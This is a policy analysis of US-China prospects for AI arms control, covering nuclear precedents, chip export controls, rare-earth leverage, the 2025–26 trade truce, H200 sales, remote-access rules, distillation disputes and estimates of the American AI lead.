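China has about 620 nuclear warheads and will probably have more than 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to American estimates cited by Feng (2026) in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*. Kroenig and Marine (2026) cite a projection of 1,500 by 2035 in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* and argue that agreements between Washington and Moscow alone are no longer enough.

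The United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss American claims that China has resumed nuclear testing.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and did not mention negotiations to reduce weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In his published remarks, Xi did not repeat the demand for deep cuts. This may be a small shift, or he may just have been polite as the host.

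Trump told Fox News the same morning that China still responded by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. The United States has roughly 3,700 in its military stockpile, so giving up 2,000 would leave it with about 1,700, nearly three times as many as China has now.

The United States and Russia have had no treaty limits on the size of their nuclear arsenals since New START expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

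Those six months passed without a treaty. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The world's nuclear arsenals are now under no enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s.

This is a poor climate for a treaty on AI, but China's nuclear argument applies to only some kinds of AI limit. China's best models are close to American ones, so a cap on the strength of new models would restrict both countries about equally. But China makes far less AI computing power than American firms do, so if both sides froze the number of chips they own, Beijing would have the same complaint it has about warheads.

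### What carries over to AI

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for AI but acknowledges that nobody can yet control military AI safely. Nuclear policy is a better model for some parts of the problem than for others.

Private ownership need not prevent an agreement on AI. The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in both countries. Chemical companies helped shape the inspection rules to protect their trade secrets, and AI companies could do the same. But an AI agreement might forbid the model a company most wants to sell, while a chemical plant can still make fertiliser under a ban on nerve gas.

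AI has commercial value, so a country that limits it could lose customers, a risk that countries did not face when they gave up medium-range missiles. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that if an agreement ended either commercial or military competition over AI, the other would still drive its development.

It is also harder to verify that a country has given up software than missiles. Inspectors watched crews burn, crush or blow up the INF missiles, and nobody could use them again. A developer who deletes a model in front of an inspector can keep a copy on a few hard drives. It therefore makes more sense to limit training than possession. The test ban similarly prohibited nuclear tests but let both countries keep their bombs. However, aircraft could detect the other side's nuclear tests by collecting radioactive dust, and they can't detect a training run this way.

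Speed is another difference. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. At McGuire's rate of one doubling every four months, AI models would double in capability seven times in that time. An AI agreement would need a limit that specialists could adjust without a new treaty, but leaders are usually reluctant to delegate that power.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing a technology in the dead zone should limit how others use it instead of what they build. Promises like those made in Lima and Shenzhen limit use, as did the 2015 promise on hacking. Governments could agree to more of them quickly and without inspectors. But a state can respond only after the damage is done, which matters far more with an escaped model than with a stolen trade secret.

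## Do export controls and supply threats help or block cooperation?

The United States and China bargain over AI while each supplies goods that the other's industry needs, whereas Cold War negotiators limited weapons that neither side sold to the other. Both countries have threatened to cut off the other's supply, mainly through *export controls*, which are government rules on which chips and other goods, software or services people may sell or rent to another country.

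Scott Bessent thinks China agreed to AI talks because it is behind, and Chris McGuire would tighten chip export controls before bargaining. If they are right, more pressure should make Beijing more willing to accept limits.

By contrast, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, blames American controls for blocking progress on international AI safety rules, which cannot work worldwide without China. Chinese officials who think Washington wants to hold their country back will probably see a safety proposal as another attempt to do so. The essay also warns that the controls could lead to war. The chips behind American AI come from Taiwan, and if Beijing thought American companies were close to an overwhelming advantage, it might move against the island.

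A third group hopes that the damage each country could do to the other will restrain them both. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how a government can use its control of a hub in the world economy as a weapon, and called this "weaponized interdependence". When two rivals each control such a hub, neither can go very far against the other without getting hurt. Fear of that harm could limit how far relations deteriorate, even if safety talks achieve nothing.

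Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept part of each of the first two views. They think the controls have slowed China but will only delay its getting very powerful AI, because it lacks computing power, not skilled engineers. They therefore want the United States to compete with China while bargaining over safety, and to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI against Communist Party rule. The paper came out in April 2025, when US tariffs on Chinese goods had just reached 145 percent.

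### How each chokehold works

Nvidia, a California company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. TSMC relies on American design software and on machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. American law covers many foreign products made with American technology, so Washington can forbid a factory in Taiwan from selling to a customer in China. China cannot quickly copy the whole supply chain, but the chips it already owns keep working, so export controls hurt it gradually, over years, as companies elsewhere move to better chips.

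China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong at high temperatures. These magnets are used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. A magnet may cost only a few dollars, but a factory cannot finish a car without it, and many manufacturers hold only a few weeks' supply.

Other countries have rare earth deposits, but they need years to build refineries. In 2010 China cut rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands. Japan has since spent some fifteen years finding other suppliers and still buys around 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent.

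The Chinese threat therefore works much faster, so in a confrontation lasting weeks, a shortage of magnets does more harm than a shortage of next year's chips.

### The escalation of 2025

| Date in 2025 | American steps | Chinese steps |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | Tariffs of 20 percent, linked to the drug fentanyl | Tariffs on energy and farm goods, and export licences for five metals |
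| April | Tariffs of up to 145 percent, and a licence requirement that stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Tariffs of up to 125 percent, and export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| May | A cut in tariffs to 30 percent, then a warning against using Huawei's AI chips and a halt to sales of chip-design software | A cut in tariffs to 10 percent, but slow approval of rare-earth licences |
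| June to August | Renewed sales of the software and the H20 | Faster licences, then pressure on Chinese companies not to buy the H20 |
| 29 September | A rule extending the trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it | |
| 9 and 10 October | A threat of a further 100 percent tariff | Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign goods containing Chinese ones |

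China's October controls were the most ambitious. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would have reviewed exports for use in advanced chips, or in AI with military potential, case by case. The controls copied the American method of restricting products made abroad, and might have let Beijing claim a say over chips that TSMC made for an American company.

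Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Trump halved the fentanyl tariff and suspended the extension of the blacklist for a year. Xi suspended the October controls for the same period, and China agreed to buy American soybeans. China kept the April licensing system but promised to approve more exports. The published terms contained no commitment on AI safety.

Both governments had reason to stop. Ford had closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets, which American arms makers also need. American share prices fell by 2.7 percent on the day Trump threatened the new tariff. China depends on exports because its own consumers are spending little, and the blacklist rule would have covered thousands of Chinese companies' subsidiaries. A long embargo would also have driven customers to build refineries elsewhere, and China would then have lost its leverage.

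These events support the view that mutual dependence restrains the two countries, though only after each had restricted the other's supplies and felt the effects of the other's restrictions. They lend less support to the idea that chip controls bring about cooperation on safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that resuming H20 sales was part of the deal over magnets. This is *linkage*, making progress on one issue depend on concessions in another, but Washington relaxed a chip control to get metals rather than cooperation on safety. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that threatening supplies gets them more than making an offer on AI safety.

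### The truce through 2026

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments set up a Board of Trade to manage commerce in goods that neither considers sensitive. The board began work during Xi's visit to Washington in September. Each country then named about $30 billion of the other's goods for lower tariffs, according to *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts* (Chan and Leung, 2026). The Chinese list has 1,619 American items, including coal, timber and medical equipment. The American list has 77 categories, including fireworks, glass Christmas ornaments and footballs.

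Thirty billion dollars is about a fifth of US exports to China in 2024 and about 7 percent of US imports from China that year. The lists leave out chips, electric vehicles and batteries. The board can give importers and farmers on both sides a stake in calm relations, but it does not cover the goods that caused the worst disputes.

The Busan truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but Trump and Xi extended it by two months, according to Reuters' *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). It now runs out in January, a few weeks after the Miami summit. The tariff cuts are not final. Before the Shenzhen meeting, American officials ruled out any announcement there on the board's work, and AsiaOne reported that both the cuts and the truce would probably wait for Miami.

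In September the White House was still asking for rare earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News. China has stopped escalating but keeps its leverage, because its officials issue export licences one at a time and can slow them whenever they choose.

The trade truce has probably helped the AI talks, because the September dialogue grew out of regular meetings between the trade negotiators. But the truce is extended only two months at a time, so Chinese and American officials have to plan AI work without knowing whether the truce will outlast the next meeting.

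### Two smaller institutions

In August 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, and her Chinese counterpart set up an exchange on the enforcement of export controls. American officials would explain their rules but not negotiate over them. Officials held the first session in Beijing the next day.

A week earlier, Washington had removed 27 Chinese organisations from a list of buyers it could not verify, after Beijing let American officials check how those organisations used American goods. The United States still tightened its chip controls that October, but it told Beijing beforehand that new rules were coming. Both the exchange and the warning were confidence-building measures.

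Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed the science agreement in 1979. A large trial in China under the agreement showed that folic acid prevents some serious birth defects. The agreement lapsed in August 2024 after American critics argued that China gained too much from it. That December the two governments renewed it for five years but confined it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI.

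Neither arrangement covers AI safety, but both outlasted new chip controls because officials had defined their scope narrowly. The two countries renewed the science agreement eleven days after Washington blacklisted about 140 Chinese chip companies and Beijing responded by banning exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. To renew it, they left out the technologies they argue about most.

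### The chips China could buy and mostly has not

The H200 gives a better test of American leverage, because here Washington offered access instead of withholding it. The H200 is Nvidia's second tier of AI chip, and a good one for training models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had been refusing nearly all such sales to China. From 15 January it would consider each application, provided that:

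- American customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders;
- sales of the chip to China and Macau stayed below half of its American sales;
- an independent American laboratory had tested the shipment;
- the buyer kept banned users from reaching the chips remotely.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In November Bessent attributed this to a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who he said were trying to develop their own chips and were many years behind.

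Bessent's explanation is incomplete. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, three times the price a year earlier, so Chinese companies plainly want the chips.

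At half their peak speed, 600,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit MIRI proposes, in about two days. Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power so that Chinese companies will buy Chinese chips. Pride may also be a reason. In July 2025 Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found the remark insulting and that regulators then urged companies to avoid the H20.

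If Beijing will not take these chips when Washington offers them, Washington is unlikely to win a safety concession in exchange for them. Nvidia's best chips might be more tempting, and the same AsiaOne article says ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow. But American pressure mostly affects Chinese companies, and the officials who would have to agree to limits on AI are willing to let those companies go without enough chips. Hsiao (2026) noted in July, in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, that even small purchases affected the balance between American leverage and Chinese self-reliance.

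### New rules in the week of a summit

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. On 31 May 2026, about two weeks after the Beijing summit, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the requirement dated from 2023, but some exporters may have thought it had lapsed with another rule. The requirement did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that others owned.

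On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the administration moved to close that gap with a new rule, described in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan 2026). A supplier needs a licence for any data centre worldwide that serves companies based in China and has more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Data centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though American companies are exempt if they report monthly.

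Twelve million units is about 330 of Nvidia's B200s or 760 H200s. A data centre with 330 B200s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers sites much smaller than anyone would use to train a frontier model. Chinese companies could still rent from many small sites, although slow connections between them would make large training runs awkward.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with He Lifeng, runs the department that helped write the newest chip restrictions. He may see no conflict between the two roles, but a Chinese official who suspects that safety talks serve containment will find it hard to ignore that he holds both.

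Yet Trump and Xi met amicably three days later, and Bessent described an understanding on military AI when he returned. Earlier controls had not stopped contact either. The American blacklisting of December 2024 came less than three weeks after the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but neither government withdrew the statement. The guidance of May 2026 did not prevent the first AI session in September.

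Export controls therefore do not mean that China will refuse to meet, but they may still hinder cooperation, since officials can attend a meeting and reveal very little. Arguments about chips took up much of the Geneva talks in 2024, and the silence about the session promised for November 2026 began in the same month as the new rule.

Fear of a quarrel may also have delayed some controls. Before the rule appeared, Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, China's ability to retaliate protected a suspected smuggling route for a time. That would be a drawback of relying on mutual dependence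 to limit how far relations deteriorate.

### The quarrel over copied models

A company that cannot get the best chips can still use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but the leading American companies' terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

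On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". China's foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson called distillation a normal technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In the same statement, the ministry offered professional discussions on AI on the basis of equality and mentioned the dialogue the two presidents had agreed on. The American and Chinese delegations held that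 dialogue in New York less than two weeks later.

Both sides are partly right. An American company that distils an open-weight model is doing nothing dishonest, because these models are released for anyone to learn from. But opening thousands of fake accounts to copy a closed model is deceptive, and the Chinese reply did not address this.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, makes it harder for chip controls to widen the American lead. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation requires access to the model being copied, so it will slow if American companies keep their strongest models to themselves. But outsiders, including Chinese officials, will then know less about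 what those models can do.

### How large is the American lead?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads among models that anyone can download. Using its own index of general ability, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the delay has averaged four months since January.

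The gap is wider in hacking. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that takes one month at Colossus 2 would take about fourteen months at Horinger.

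| Measure | Gap | What it leaves out | What it implies for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability of open-weight models | About three months | Unreleased American models and Chinese models with secret weights | Little, because China can expect to catch up before a negotiation ends |
| Hacking ability of open-weight models | Six to seven months | Whether a developer has held its model back, as Moonshot later did | More, since American companies have defensive tools that China lacks |
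| One of the largest data centres in each country | About 7 percent | Each country's total, rented or smuggled chips, and better algorithms | Most, as long as Chinese factories cannot supply enough good chips |

These figures are compatible because, as Brundage and Werner explain, a tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold increase in performance. A country with far fewer chips can stay only a few months behind by using them well and learning from the leader, but it cannot run as many copies of its models at once. That could matter a great deal if companies use thousands of AI agents to do research.

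The lead in models is so short that it would be hard to use for both caution and bargaining. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most of the 93-day lead if it stopped progress completely, although in practice it would not. The lead in computing power is more useful to a negotiator because it will last longer.

### How long mutual dependence might last

Neither country can prevent retaliation by cutting off supplies first. If Washington cuts off chips, Beijing can still cut off magnets the next day. This makes the balance fairly stable, much as the ability to retaliate does between nuclear powers, and the retreat at Busan fits that comparison.

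A government loses some leverage each time it restricts supplies or threatens to, because customers look for other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. China is building its own chip industry and keeping American chips out, partly to depend less on American suppliers. Bessent says Washington wants to "de-risk" rather than separate the two economies, but as either side becomes less dependent on the other, it has less reason for restraint.

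The fear of losing supplies also does not reduce some of the dangers that worry supporters of a floor. A ship's captain deciding how to respond to a stray drone will not be thinking about magnet supplies. Heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent war in 1914. Dependence also does not make AI developers more careful, and Beijing's wish to escape it gives Chinese companies another reason to hurry.

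Stockpiles could make the balance less stable. A government that had secretly stored two years' supply of the goods it feared losing could cut off its rival first and wait out any retaliation. Beijing has so far left the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, where they don't help it prepare for an embargo. Suddenly bringing them to the mainland would please Chinese companies, but it might worry American officials, who would have to guess whether Beijing was relaxing its policy or preparing for the truce to end.
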